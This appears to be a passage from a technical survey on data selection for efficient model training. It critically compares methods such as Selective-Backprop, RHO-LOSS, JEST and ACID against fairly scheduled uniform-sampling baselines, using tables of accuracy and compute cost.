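Suppose uniform training runs for 100 epochs and takes 100 hours. A proposed method discards a random 40% of the examples in each epoch, without scoring any, so its 100 epochs take 60 hours. The learning rate reaches zero at epoch 100 in both runs. The accuracies below are hypothetical.

| Hours | Uniform, 100-hour schedule | New method | Uniform, 60-hour schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
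| 30 | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| 60 | 86% | 93% (finished) | 93% (finished) |
| 90 | 93% | | |
| 100 | 94% (finished) | | |

The selection method reaches 93% accuracy in 60 hours, but so does uniform sampling on a 60-hour schedule. The method's 1.5-times speedup over the baseline, which takes 90 hours, therefore comes entirely from the shorter schedule. Shortening the schedule also lowers final accuracy by one percentage point.

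The length of the baseline's training schedule can greatly change the measured speedup. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) reports results for the same ordinary training method on three schedules. With 200 epochs, it first reached 90% accuracy at epoch 108 and finished at 95.49%. With 100 epochs, it reached 90% at epoch 58 and finished at 94.98%. With 60 epochs, it reached 90% at epoch 39 and finished at 94.55%. The paper's own method, which changes the optimizer's momentum during training, reached 90% in 47 epochs and finished at about 95.0%. It reached 90% 2.3 times faster than the 200-epoch baseline, but only 1.2 times faster than the 100-epoch baseline, which had about the same final accuracy.

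Language models behave the same way. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters and tuned a separate decay schedule for each of several budgets. Partway through a run planned for the longest budget, the model was clearly worse than one whose schedule ended at that point.

Kaddour and colleagues set out a fair protocol in *No Train No Gain*. Every method gets the same fixed budget, its learning rate decays on a schedule set in the same unit as the budget, and the comparison uses only the final models. They found unfair learning-rate schedules in several papers they re-examined, including the original Selective-Backprop paper.

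Elapsed time varies between machines, so Kaddour and colleagues time an average update on one reference machine and multiply that time by the number of updates. This lets them run experiments on any available hardware.

Another solution is to keep the learning rate constant in the main run. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a family of language models this way. Whenever the team needed a finished model, it copied the current one and decayed the learning rate on the copy. The main run continued unchanged, so finished models at different budgets were comparable.

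A comparison that uses a fair training schedule can still be misleading if the baseline has a poor learning rate. In one reinforcement-learning setup from *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), doubling the learning rate cut the accuracy of uniform sampling from 40.95% to 36.89%. This drop of 4.06 percentage points is larger than many of the gains reported for hard-example selection.

### Training BERT for a day

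Kaddour and colleagues applied their protocol to Selective-Backprop, which favours examples with a high loss, and RHO-LOSS, which favours examples with a high reducible loss. They trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on one graphics processor for 6, 12 or 24 hours. The text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages large enough that no run needed to repeat any of it.

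After training, they fine-tuned the models on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Test and budget | Uniform | Selective-Backprop | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, 6 hours | 77.1 ± 0.2 | 75.3 ± 0.6 | 75.7 ± 0.1 |
| GLUE, 12 hours | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 76.6 ± 0.4 | 76.5 ± 1.3 |
| GLUE, 24 hours | 78.3 ± 1.1 | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 0.2 |
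| SuperGLUE, 6 hours | 57.8 ± 0.9 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 57.6 ± 1.1 |
| SuperGLUE, 12 hours | 58.5 ± 1.1 | 59.1 ± 0.9 | 57.8 ± 0.6 |
| SuperGLUE, 24 hours | 58.6 ± 1.2 | 58.5 ± 0.4 | 58.7 ± 0.7 |

Selective-Backprop and RHO-LOSS both scored clearly below uniform sampling on GLUE after 6 hours. After 24 hours the gaps were smaller than the standard deviation for uniform sampling, so those scores are effectively tied, as are the SuperGLUE scores. The methods differed more clearly in their loss on held-out text, which after 24 hours was 2.10 for uniform sampling, 2.18 for Selective-Backprop and 2.16 for RHO-LOSS, with standard deviations of at most 0.02.

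Kaddour and colleagues also ran 12-hour tests on a mixture of books and Wikipedia, and on MiniPile, a varied collection that includes code and mathematics. Neither method achieved a lower held-out loss than the baseline on any of the three datasets. The comparison favoured RHO-LOSS because it did not count the training of the reference model, which was the same size as the main model and trained for up to 12 hours.

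In tuning, Selective-Backprop and RHO-LOSS both did best with the weakest selection tested. For Selective-Backprop, this meant keeping about half of the examples, rather than a third or a quarter. For RHO-LOSS, it meant using 2 candidates per training example, rather than 3, 4 or 10.

In theory, a low candidate ratio should work best. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) derives an optimum of exactly 2 in a model where the candidates' scores are normally distributed. Keeping the better half of the candidates raises the average score by 0.80 standard deviations. Keeping the best tenth raises it by about 1.75, which is little more than twice the benefit for five times as much scoring.

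### When scoring is free

The time spent on scoring might have cancelled out a real benefit, since both methods made fewer updates than uniform sampling in the same time. To check, Kaddour and colleagues repeated the 12-hour test on C4 without counting scoring time, so every method made the same number of updates. This time RHO-LOSS used its published ratio of 10. The predicted times come from the earlier formula, (ρ + 3)/3.

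| Method | Held-out loss | GLUE | Measured time, relative to uniform | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.21 | 77.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Selective-Backprop | 2.23 | 77.9 | 1.7 | 1.67 |
| RHO-LOSS | 2.19 | 77.2 | 5.3 | 4.33 |

The formula is accurate for Selective-Backprop but underestimates the time RHO-LOSS takes per update, perhaps because it ignores memory traffic and data handling. At the measured speed, RHO-LOSS would have to reach its target in 19% of the usual updates to break even, rather than the 23% the formula gives.

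Even with the compute for scoring excluded, RHO-LOSS improved held-out loss by only 0.02 over the baseline and scored 0.6 points lower on GLUE. Selective-Backprop roughly tied with the baseline. Reducing the compute used for scoring therefore couldn't have made either method clearly worthwhile in this setting.

The protocol can detect a speedup. The same study tested layer stacking, which starts with a shallow model and deepens it by copying its layers. Stacking raised another language model's score from 34.2 to 38.9 at the 6-hour budget, but the advantage had disappeared by 24 hours.

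These tests covered only small models trained for at most a day, and Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that much longer runs could give different results. They argue that an efficient method should help most when compute is limited, but that isn't obvious for hard-example selection, because a model needs time to learn the easy examples before skipping them saves anything. No run repeated its data either, so there were no repeats of already learned passages to skip. The noise also differed, since RHO-LOSS achieved its largest speedup on clothing photographs with unreliable labels, and BERT's training uses no human labels. C4 does have known quality problems, however, so the training text wasn't all clean.

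### Keeping a random part of each batch

Balles and colleagues added a baseline that the original tests of Selective-Backprop lacked. It runs a forward pass on each batch, then trains on a random part of the batch instead of the part with the highest losses. The baseline and Selective-Backprop train on the same number of examples, make the same number of updates and follow the same schedule, so any difference in accuracy comes from which examples they keep.

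A comparison with full training can't isolate the effect of how examples are chosen, because skipping half of the backward passes saves time whichever examples the program skips. Random skipping is ordinary training with smaller batches, or with fewer updates and a faster learning-rate decay.

Balles and colleagues found that keeping the high-loss part of each batch didn't consistently beat keeping a random part. They tested five combinations of model and dataset: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and film reviews (with a fine-tuned BERT). The result was similar when they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and when they enlarged the candidate batches so that every update used a full-size training batch.

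If hard-example selection only matches random selection in accuracy, it is less efficient, because random selection doesn't need a scoring pass. To keep the two methods comparable, the experiments included the compute for a scoring pass in both totals.

They also tested gradient matching, which selects a small weighted set of examples whose average last-layer gradient is close to that of the whole batch. If a batch contains two near-identical images with high losses, this method can keep one and double its weight. Gradient matching matched or beat loss-based selection, especially when keeping few examples, but it didn't consistently beat random selection either.

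*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* offers an explanation. The batch is a random sample, so its average gradient contains noise, which a perfect match also reproduces. Matching can therefore do no better than training on the full batch. To do better, a rule has to favour examples whose gradients have a higher signal-to-noise ratio. In the paper's model, the best half of a batch beats the whole batch only if its average signal-to-noise ratio is more than twice the harmonic mean for all the examples. In real batches used to fine-tune language models, the best half's average was 2 to 6 times the harmonic mean, so selection could help if a program can identify the best half.

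A selected subset can beat a random one of the same size and still be worse than using all the data. In *Does High Signal-to-Noise Ratio Identify Better Training Data for Seismic Deep Learning?* (2026), training on records with clear signals gave better results on unfiltered test data than training on an equally large random subset, but not better than training on all available records. A complete test therefore needs both a random subset and a run that samples uniformly from all the data, shortened to take the same time.

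### The MosaicML measurements

The best-known practical evidence for Selective-Backprop is in MosaicML's *Selective Backprop*, a documentation page for the company's training software. Selection cut the training time of a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet from 5 hours 43 minutes to 5 hours 22 minutes (6%), and accuracy stayed at 76.46%. On CIFAR-10, it cut training time from 35.6 to 32.6 minutes (8%), and accuracy rose from 93.16% to 93.32%.

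MosaicML's settings are much milder than those in the original paper. Selection starts halfway through training and ends 90% of the way through. During that period, two of every three batches lose half their examples, and the third is unchanged. The program scores images at half their height and width, which cuts the scoring computation by about three quarters. Over the whole run, it skips only about 13% of the backward passes.

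The results table compares each selection run only with a full-length baseline. Cutting ordinary ImageNet training from 90 epochs to about 84.5 would have saved the same 21 minutes. In the momentum experiment, halving the schedule lowered accuracy by only half a point, so a 6% cut might reduce it too little to notice. The measurements show that mild selection is harmless, but not that choosing examples by loss made the saving possible.

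*Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling* (Cheng, Li and Bian, 2025) reports savings of up to nearly 45% of elapsed time with no loss of performance. This result needs to be compared with a uniform run shortened by 45%. If the uniform run did noticeably worse, the result would be strong evidence for the paper's selection rule.

### Comparing many methods at once

*Diversified Batch Selection for Training Acceleration* (Hong, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) compares several rules that kept the same number of examples from each candidate batch. Its own method, DivBS, picks examples one at a time to cover gradient directions that earlier picks missed. The accuracies below come from the paper, and the computation figures, given as a share of full training, come from the cost formula.

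| Rule and share kept | Computation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, 10% | 0.43 | 92.7% | 65.1% | 37.1% |
| Largest gradient, 10% | 0.43 | 65.2% | 64.7% | 37.2% |
| DivBS, 10% | 0.43 | 94.7% | 73.1% | 50.8% |
| Uniform, 10% | 0.10 | 92.1% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| Uniform, 30% | 0.30 | 94.6% | 76.0% | 53.8% |
| All examples | 1.00 | 95.5% | 77.3% | 56.8% |

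When each rule kept 10% of the examples, choosing by loss or gradient size did much worse than uniform sampling on the two harder datasets, while DivBS did better than uniform sampling. But uniform sampling at 30% takes less computation than DivBS at 10%, roughly matches its accuracy on CIFAR-10, and beats it by about 3 points on the other two datasets.

DivBS compares better with uniform sampling on measured time. A CIFAR-10 epoch took 13.9 seconds with DivBS, 13.2 with uniform sampling and 44.7 with full training. Training on a random tenth of the images should take about 4.5 seconds, so the uniform run was probably doing avoidable work, such as loading images that it then skipped.

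Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, measured selection and training time together. They tested 11 ways of choosing a subset before training and, for each budget, gave every method its best combination of subset size and number of epochs. At all 16 budgets, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, the best result came from a form of random sampling or from a full-data run, often a shortened one. The best selection method that fit the budget trailed by 0.2 to 7.1 points.

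On ImageNet, with about 18 GPU-hours per method including selection, shortened training on all the data reached 66.17% accuracy and a random subset balanced between classes reached 65.83%. Herding, which picks images whose average features match those of their class, spent 5.45 hours on selection and reached 64.12%. When Liu and Han didn't count herding's selection time, the best method stayed the same in all 16 comparisons, so selection time alone doesn't explain herding's weaker results.

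Choosing the hardest images was much less accurate than random selection when the subset was small. With 5% of CIFAR-10, selection by early prediction error gave 15% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5%. When subsets contained at least half of the data, a rule that favours images the model keeps forgetting often gave the highest accuracy, but the differences between methods were small. These tests used a small classifier and subsets chosen before training, so they don't rule out a benefit from rescoring examples during training.

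Some recent comparisons still leave out the uniform sampling baseline. For example, the main tables of *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* include selection by loss, gradient size and reducible loss, but not random selection.

Fine-tuning results are more mixed. *DataFlex* (2026) compared selectors on the language model Mistral-7B. Selection by loss scored 0.400 and random selection scored 0.393, both about the same as ordinary training. LESS, which compares gradients with those of the target tasks, scored 5.8 points above ordinary training. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), a model that learns to rate answers scored 70.5% when trained on a difficult tenth of the data, 68.0% on a random tenth and 71.1% on the full set. The two tenths contain the same number of examples, but the comparison does not equalize total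 computation.

Luo and colleagues reported that an embedding-based selector for instruction data beat balanced random selection at equal total computation only once it selected about 326,000 examples.

Two further studies report gains at a fixed budget. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that training on a selected 80% of the data beat training on either a random 80% or the full dataset with the same computation. The rule removed data with both very high and very low losses, so the result supports avoiding noise as much as finding hard examples. In *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025), selection averaged 92.5% accuracy on handwritten digits across four budgets, against 87.6% for random sampling. But the random baseline stayed between 87% and 88% as its budget grew tenfold, which suggests that something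 other than the choice of examples limited its accuracy.

Selecting hard examples can also stop helping when the training set has few left. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), mining hard negatives was no better than choosing negatives at random over three seeds. The model already separated its training data almost perfectly, and the training examples that were still hard were unlike those that would be hard in new locations.

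In *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025), the selection rule that needed the fewest epochs to reach a target accuracy still took about 11% more time than random sampling, because choosing each batch was slow. A simpler rule needed 23 fewer epochs than random sampling's 137 and reached the target in 15% less time.

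## Scoring with much smaller models

In 2023, Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided scoring examples with the large model by using two small models to compute both terms of the reducible loss. The large model then trains on the examples selected by this score.

### Two small models choose for a large one

The method goes by the name ClassAct for image classification and ActiveCLIP for captioned images. It needs a small reference model, trained beforehand, and a second small model of the same design, the online model, which starts from random parameters. Each update has four steps:

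1. The program draws a candidate batch uniformly, twice as large as the training batch.
2. Both small models process it, and each example's score is the online model's loss minus the reference model's.
3. The program draws the training batch at random, with chances proportional to the exponential of the scores.
4. The learner and the online model each take a training step on that batch.

The online model stands in for the learner because it trains on the same examples in the same order. It will be less accurate than the learner, but that matters little if roughly the same examples are hard for both.

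Evans and colleagues also show what the score measures when the two small models have similar parameters:

score ≈ (w_online − w_reference) · g

Here g is the gradient of the online model's loss on the example. The score is high when a training step on the example would move the online model towards the reference model. A mislabelled example may have a large gradient, but it tends to score low because the gradient points in some other direction.

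The first experiments used full-size scorers to train a ViT-B for three epochs on JFT-300M, a Google collection of photographs in 18,292 categories. Choosing the examples with the highest loss was only marginally better than uniform sampling, while selecting them with a reference model saved 33% of the updates. About 20% of JFT's labels are wrong, which probably explains much of the difference.

Evans and colleagues then trained a ViT-L learner with progressively smaller scorers. The learner needed 31% fewer updates with ViT-B scorers and 26% fewer with ViT-Ti scorers, which take about a fiftieth of the learner's computation per forward pass. With the smallest scorers, up to a thousand times smaller than the learner, it needed 16% fewer updates.

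Choosing examples by low reference loss alone worked with ViT-B scorers but did much worse with smaller ones, probably because a tiny model has a low loss only on simple images, so this method discards many images that a large model could learn from. Subtracting one tiny model's loss from another's mostly cancels the limitations they share.

### Checking the compute saving

The compute condition and operation counts from earlier make the 26% result easy to check. With two candidates per training example and β = 0.74, the left-hand side, in billions of operations, is

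(3 × 61.6 + 2 × 2.6) × 0.74 + 3 × 1.3 = 144.5

A uniform update takes 184.8, so the saving is 22%. Adding the online model's own updates lowers the saving to 20%. The published figure of "up to 25%" probably leaves out the training of both small models, since counting only the scoring passes gives 24% and the paper describes its total for this experiment as the learner's efficiency multiplied by the scoring overhead.

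The paper's headline is easy to misread because it combines results from different runs. It gives 46% fewer updates on JFT and 51% fewer on ALIGN, a collection of 1.8 billion captioned web images, alongside a 25% saving in computation. If ViT-Ti scorers had saved 46% of a ViT-L's updates, the compute saving would have been about 40%, so the 46% must come from a different run than the 25%. The 51% came from the run with ViT-B scorers, which used far more computation than uniform sampling.

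The ALIGN results include both scorer sizes for a ViT-B learner. The benchmarks test whether the model can match an ImageNet photograph to its category name without further training (zero-shot classification), and whether it can find the right caption for a COCO image or the right image for a caption.

| Benchmark | Updates saved, ViT-B scorers | Computation, ViT-B scorers | Updates saved, ViT-Ti scorers | Computation, ViT-Ti scorers |
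|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51% | 163% more | 43% | 26% less |
| COCO, finding captions | 48% | 172% more | 39% | 21% less |
| COCO, finding images | 47% | 176% more | 38% | 20% less |

These compute figures do include the training of both small models, so they are the best evidence that small scorers can save computation overall.

Scoring with smaller models saves computation only if the learner is much larger than the scorers or needs far fewer updates. On half of JFT, ViT-Ti scorers cut a ViT-B learner's updates by 18% but computation by only 3%, and counting the online model's updates turns that saving into a small loss. In the same test, RHO-LOSS, which scores with the learner itself, saved no updates and used 79% more computation.

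Evans and colleagues also tried training the reference model during the run instead of beforehand. This saved 17% of the updates, and they list a 2% compute saving. But the reference model trained on ten times as many examples as the learner. By the paper's operation counts, that takes 39 billion operations per update, compared with 52.8 billion for training the learner, so this version can't have saved computation in that test.

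### Why a contrastive batch needs a joint choice

JEST (2024), by an overlapping team at Google DeepMind, goes back to scoring with full-size models but scores whole batches instead of single examples. It scores batches because models such as CLIP learn from captioned images by contrastive training, which compares every image in a batch with every caption. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for each caption. Training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Each JEST training batch holds 32,768 captioned images, which makes 32,768 correct pairings and about a billion wrong ones.

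How much the model can learn from an example depends on the other examples in the batch. A photograph of a husky is easy to match with its caption if the other captions describe teapots, but harder if several describe wolves.

Suppose the program must pick two of three captioned images. Paired with their own captions, the images have learnability scores of 0.5 for a husky, 0.4 for a teapot and 0.3 for a wolf. The model already distinguishes huskies from teapots, so pairing either image with the other's caption scores 0, but the same two mismatched pairings for the husky and the wolf add up to 0.6. Picking the highest individual scores gives the husky and the teapot, which total 0.9, while the husky and the wolf total 1.4.

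Comparing all possible batches would be hopeless, so Evans and colleagues build one in chunks:

1. The learner and the reference model compute embeddings for the whole candidate batch, for example 163,840 captioned images.
2. The program fills in a grid with the learner's loss minus the reference model's loss for every image and caption.
3. It draws a first chunk of 2,048 examples, favouring those whose own pairings score highest.
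4. It adds to each remaining candidate's score the grid entries that link it to the examples already chosen, then draws another 2,048.
5. It repeats the fourth step until it has 16 chunks.

The forward passes happen only once, so the extra rounds mainly involve adding up numbers in the grid. The finished batches were as learnable as those from a brute-force search with thousands of rounds.

Choosing examples jointly mattered most when selection was strong. When JEST kept one candidate in ten, it raised average benchmark accuracy by up to 6 points over uniform sampling with the same number of training examples. Choosing examples individually with the same reference model showed no such improvement as the program discarded more data. Strong selection also made training unstable until Evans and colleagues changed a setting of the Adam optimizer, a fix already known from training with very large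 batches. Adding importance weights made the results worse, as in Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments.

This argument applies only to training objectives that compare examples within a batch. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) describes an objective for captioned images that makes no such comparisons. With an objective like this, the grid would have no useful entries outside the diagonal. Accuracy with the *LeVLJEPA* objective stayed the same for batches of 1,024 to 4,096 examples, while CLIP's improved with batch size.

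### Scoring at low resolution

Flexi-JEST cuts the overhead from 133% to 10% by using low-resolution images for all of the scoring and half of the training. With five candidates per training example, scoring takes 1.4 units of computation and training takes 1.92, compared with 3 for a uniform update at full resolution.

The low-resolution training also improves scoring, because a learner that has only seen high-resolution images scores low-resolution ones badly. Without it, Flexi-JEST did worse than uniform sampling. Training on a quarter of the data at low resolution was enough to make it do better.

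### The baseline behind the thirteenfold saving

Evans and colleagues report up to 13 times fewer iterations and 10 times less computation than SigLIP, a CLIP-type model trained with uniform sampling on 40 billion examples, counting repeats. The versions marked "++" use a reference model trained on about 600 million carefully filtered image-caption pairs. The COCO column in the table averages the two retrieval directions.

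| Run | Training examples | Computation, as a share of SigLIP's | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, uniform | 40 billion | 100% | 76.7 | 56.3 |
| Uniform, shorter run | 4 billion | 10% | 73.6 | 52.5 |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 23% | 76.9 | 61.8 |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 11% | 75.8 | 59.6 |
| Reference model | 5 billion | 13% | 67.1 | 65.5 |

With uniform training, accuracy had almost levelled off by 40 billion examples, and the last 36 billion raised ImageNet accuracy by only 3.1 points. A modest gain in accuracy therefore saves a large number of examples, as it did for RHO-LOSS on clothing photographs. The tenfold saving also depends on averaging the benchmarks, because Flexi-JEST++ was slightly worse than SigLIP on ImageNet and made up the difference on COCO.

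The count leaves out the training of the reference model, which saw more examples than the learner did. Including it raises the total for Flexi-JEST++ from 11% of SigLIP's computation to about 24%, and for JEST++ from 23% to 36%. The tenfold reduction becomes roughly fourfold, even without counting the pass that computes and stores the reference embeddings. A uniform run given 24% of SigLIP's computation would presumably score between the first two rows of the table. Flexi-JEST++ would still be clearly ahead on COCO, but it might not be ahead on ImageNet.

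Savings are much smaller in a shorter comparison. Evans and colleagues trained a model on 3 billion examples with uniform sampling and recorded when JEST reached the same average accuracy. The last column uses JEST's compute per update, which is ρ + 2 units, compared with 3 for uniform sampling.

| Candidate ratio | Examples JEST needed | Step saving | Computation relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
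| 2 | 2 billion | 1.5 times | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1 billion | 3 times | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.67 billion | 4.5 times | 0.89 |

If anything, this comparison favours uniform sampling, because JEST's learning rate was still decaying when it caught up with uniform sampling. JEST saved at most 22%. Training a reference model for ten epochs on 100 million curated pairs, as in the paper's other experiments, would add 0.33 to the last column, so JEST would save nothing unless several runs shared the reference model.

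### Steering towards curated data

An example with a low loss under the reference model resembles the data that model was trained on. If those data are cleaner than the learner's, selection by reducible loss also filters for quality, and some of the gain comes from that filtering rather than from choosing examples that are hard for the learner.

The ActiveCLIP experiments roughly separate the effect of the reference model's training data from the effect of the dataset it selects from. Evans and colleagues trained reference models on ALIGN, which is large and noisy, and on LTIP, which has 312 million better images with longer descriptions. They then used each model to select training examples from each dataset. Accuracy gains are in points over uniform sampling from the same dataset, with 800 million training examples in every run.

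| Learner's data | Reference model's data | Updates saved, ImageNet | Gain, ImageNet | Gain, COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | ALIGN | 23% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| ALIGN | LTIP | 48% | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| LTIP | LTIP | 16% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| LTIP | ALIGN | 0% | −0.1 | 1.2 |

On ALIGN, about 70% of the ImageNet gain depended on the cleaner reference data. The remaining 2.2 points may also come partly from avoiding bad captions, since a model trained on noisy data can still recognise many mismatches. When both models used the cleaner dataset, the gain was small.

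The JEST experiments support the same conclusion more strongly. Evans and colleagues trained reference models on four subsets of WebLI, Google's collection of captioned web images, and applied JEST to the full collection with each. Strong curation gave a 2.7% improvement over uniform sampling, moderate curation 1.5%, and weak curation only 0.3%. The more strictly curated reference models were less accurate, so their accuracy can't explain the gains. JEST++ also made offline filtering redundant. Training on the unfiltered collection lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.2 points with uniform sampling but by only 0.2 with JEST++.

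In the SigLIP comparison, selection appears to have steered training toward the reference model's strengths. That model is very good at COCO retrieval and poor at ImageNet, and JEST++ gained 5.5 points over SigLIP on COCO and 0.2 on ImageNet. ActiveCLIP's variant with SigLIP's training objective similarly gained about 3 points on COCO and none on ImageNet at 3 billion examples.

Still, selection did more than copy the curated data. Across eight benchmarks, the reference model averaged 70.2, SigLIP 76.4 and JEST++ 78.2. The reference model scored 64.1 at recognising types of car, compared with 89.5 for JEST++, which learned from a much broader collection. Using the learner's own loss also helped. When the program kept only a small share of candidates, selecting by reducible loss worked better than selecting by low reference loss alone. These runs lack a baseline trained on a uniform sample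 of mixed curated and raw pairs, which would show how much of the improvement is possible without scoring.

Selecting for high loss alone did little for JEST, as on JFT. It gave small gains when JEST kept half of the candidates but became harmful as selection got stronger, and choosing examples jointly made the harm worse. In *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) similarly found that on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned images, choosing either the highest or the lowest losses could do worse than choosing at random. They also found that filtering with an outside model trained on 400 million pairs beat training on the full dataset.

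Zhao and colleagues propose a rule that needs no outside model. It compares how well an image and its caption match under the current model and under an earlier version. A mismatched pair whose score keeps rising is probably being memorized, so the rule gives preference to pairs whose scores have fallen. They report matching full training on CC3M with 70% fewer iterations. The method still runs a forward pass on every example, so by the earlier formula, keeping 30% of the examples would take 53% to 63% of the usual computation, depending on whether it reuses the activations from that pass.

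### Larger reference models and SigLIP 2

Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) then reversed the relative sizes in *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, using JEST's selection with reference models larger than the learner. They wanted to make small models that need little compute to run after training. The best reference model was a ViT-B for a ViT-Ti learner, a ViT-L for a ViT-S and the even larger ViT-g for a ViT-B. Accuracy stopped improving beyond those sizes.

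They explain this as a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's predictions. Suppose the program draws examples in proportion to p, the probability that the reference model gives the correct match. If the learner gives that match probability q, an example's expected contribution to the loss is proportional to −p · log q. Ordinary distillation sums the same expression over all possible matches, including the wrong ones.

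The method, called ACID, beat both uniform sampling and ordinary distillation at 3 billion training examples. It did worse than ordinary distillation on 4 of 27 benchmarks, including ones for cars and textures, perhaps because selection had filtered out relevant images. Combining ACID with ordinary distillation gave the best models. One of them reached 74.9% on ImageNet with 7.1 billion operations per prediction, while a MobileCLIP model reached 72.6% with 7.6 billion.

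The comparison with uniform sampling counts only training examples, so these results give little information about the computation for training. Scoring five candidates with a ViT-L takes about 22 times as much computation as training a ViT-S on one example, according to the operation counts in the ClassAct paper. Storing the embeddings can spread the scoring computation over many runs.

Google DeepMind then used ACID in a released family of models. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes four sizes, each trained on 40 billion examples without this kind of selection. Only the two smallest fixed-resolution models, both ViT-Bs, were then trained on another 4 billion examples using ACID. The program kept half of the candidates for one model and a quarter for the other, which Tschannen and colleagues judged worth the extra computation. The reference model was a larger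 SigLIP 2 model, fine-tuned on a billion examples from the curated data used for JEST.

The best-documented practical use is a short finishing stage that improves small models, with no claim to reduce training compute. The new version's ViT-B at 256-pixel resolution scored 79.1% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% for the original SigLIP, but the data and training objectives also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to selection.

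### Tests outside Google

ACID and SigLIP 2 both share authors with JEST. Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* that neither JEST nor ACID has a public implementation, which makes independent replication difficult.

Ghosh and colleagues offer an open alternative that doesn't use loss. They label the objects in 128 million captioned images beforehand, then pick a fifth of each candidate batch so that common objects don't dominate rare ones. With the original captions, this raised a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 17.3% to 21.9% at the same number of training examples, and a SigLIP model's from 17.2% to 24.1%. That comparison leaves out the labelling, which takes several large models. Still, the gains show that a better mix of examples can help a contrastive model a lot without measuring difficulty.

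In *Model Steering*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closest to an outside test of reducible loss for image-text training. Their method, DRRho-CLIP, uses reducible loss to weight the comparisons between images and captions. They also prove a bound on the model's error on new data that depends on how much the reducible loss varies between examples. A good reference model has high loss on the same examples as the best possible model would, so subtracting its loss removes much of the variation and tightens the bound.

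With OpenAI's public CLIP model as the reference, a ViT-B trained on 192 million filtered pairs reached 68.8% on ImageNet, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training on the same data and 63.3% for the reference model itself. Wei and colleagues also report matching ordinary training with about half the data. Their run took 376 GPU-hours, and they estimate that training the reference model took about 6,400 on older hardware. The method makes sense because that model already exists and anyone can download it.

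### Small scorers for text

Other researchers have applied the same ideas to text. *Dynamic Jointly Batch Selection for Data Efficient Machine Translation Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives higher scores to sentence pairs whose embeddings are similar under the reference model but not yet under the learner. *Selective Contrastive Learning For Gloss Free Sign Language Translation* (2026) builds contrastive batches one example at a time, using saved versions of a reference model to evaluate the wrong pairings.

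Small scorers also work for fine-tuning language models, though less predictably. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters selected training data for one with 8 billion. The larger model then averaged 30.2% accuracy, compared with 31.3% when it selected its own data. Scoring with the smaller model took about a thirteenth as much computation as scoring with the larger one.

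*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that larger scorers generally chose better data across four model families, though in some cases a smaller scorer beat the target model itself. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that some small scorers worked and others didn't, with no clear link to how much text they had trained on. On three of five tasks, a newer 3-billion-parameter model chose better data for a 7-billion-parameter model than the larger model chose for itself.

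## Dropping easy examples between epochs or before training

Using a small model to score examples takes less compute per score. If training repeats its data, the program can also reuse each score. After the first epoch, it already has a loss for every example, so it can skip some easy ones in the next epoch without a separate scoring pass. Or it can score the dataset once before training, delete part of it, and train on the rest.

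### Dropping what the model already predicts

*Progressive Data Dropout* (M S, Hao et al., 2025) trains on an example only while the model gives its correct label a probability below a threshold, usually 0.3. Nearly every example qualifies at first, but the number falls steeply as the model learns. The final epoch uses the whole dataset again.

The paper's headline result is its largest reduction in "effective epochs": EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, needed 24.8 on CIFAR-100 instead of 200, or 0.124 times as many. Effective epochs count only the examples that go through the backward pass. The program still runs a forward pass on every example in every epoch to compare it with the threshold, so the run takes about 0.46 of the usual computation by the earlier formula, 1/3 + f.

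| Run on CIFAR-100 | Effective epochs | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 200 | 1.00 | 66.3% |
| Ordinary training, shortened | 25 | 0.13 | 63.3% |
| Dropping easy examples | 24.8 | 0.46 | 67.2% |
| Dropping at random, fixed rate | 24.8 | 0.12 | 66.8% |
| Dropping at random, number set by difficulty | 35 | 0.51 | 71.0% |

M S and colleagues tested a baseline shortened to use the same number of backward passes as training that drops easy examples. A baseline with the same total computation would instead run for about 91 epochs. It would probably score between 63.7%, the result for 50 epochs, and 66.3%, so dropping easy examples would still be ahead by one to three points.

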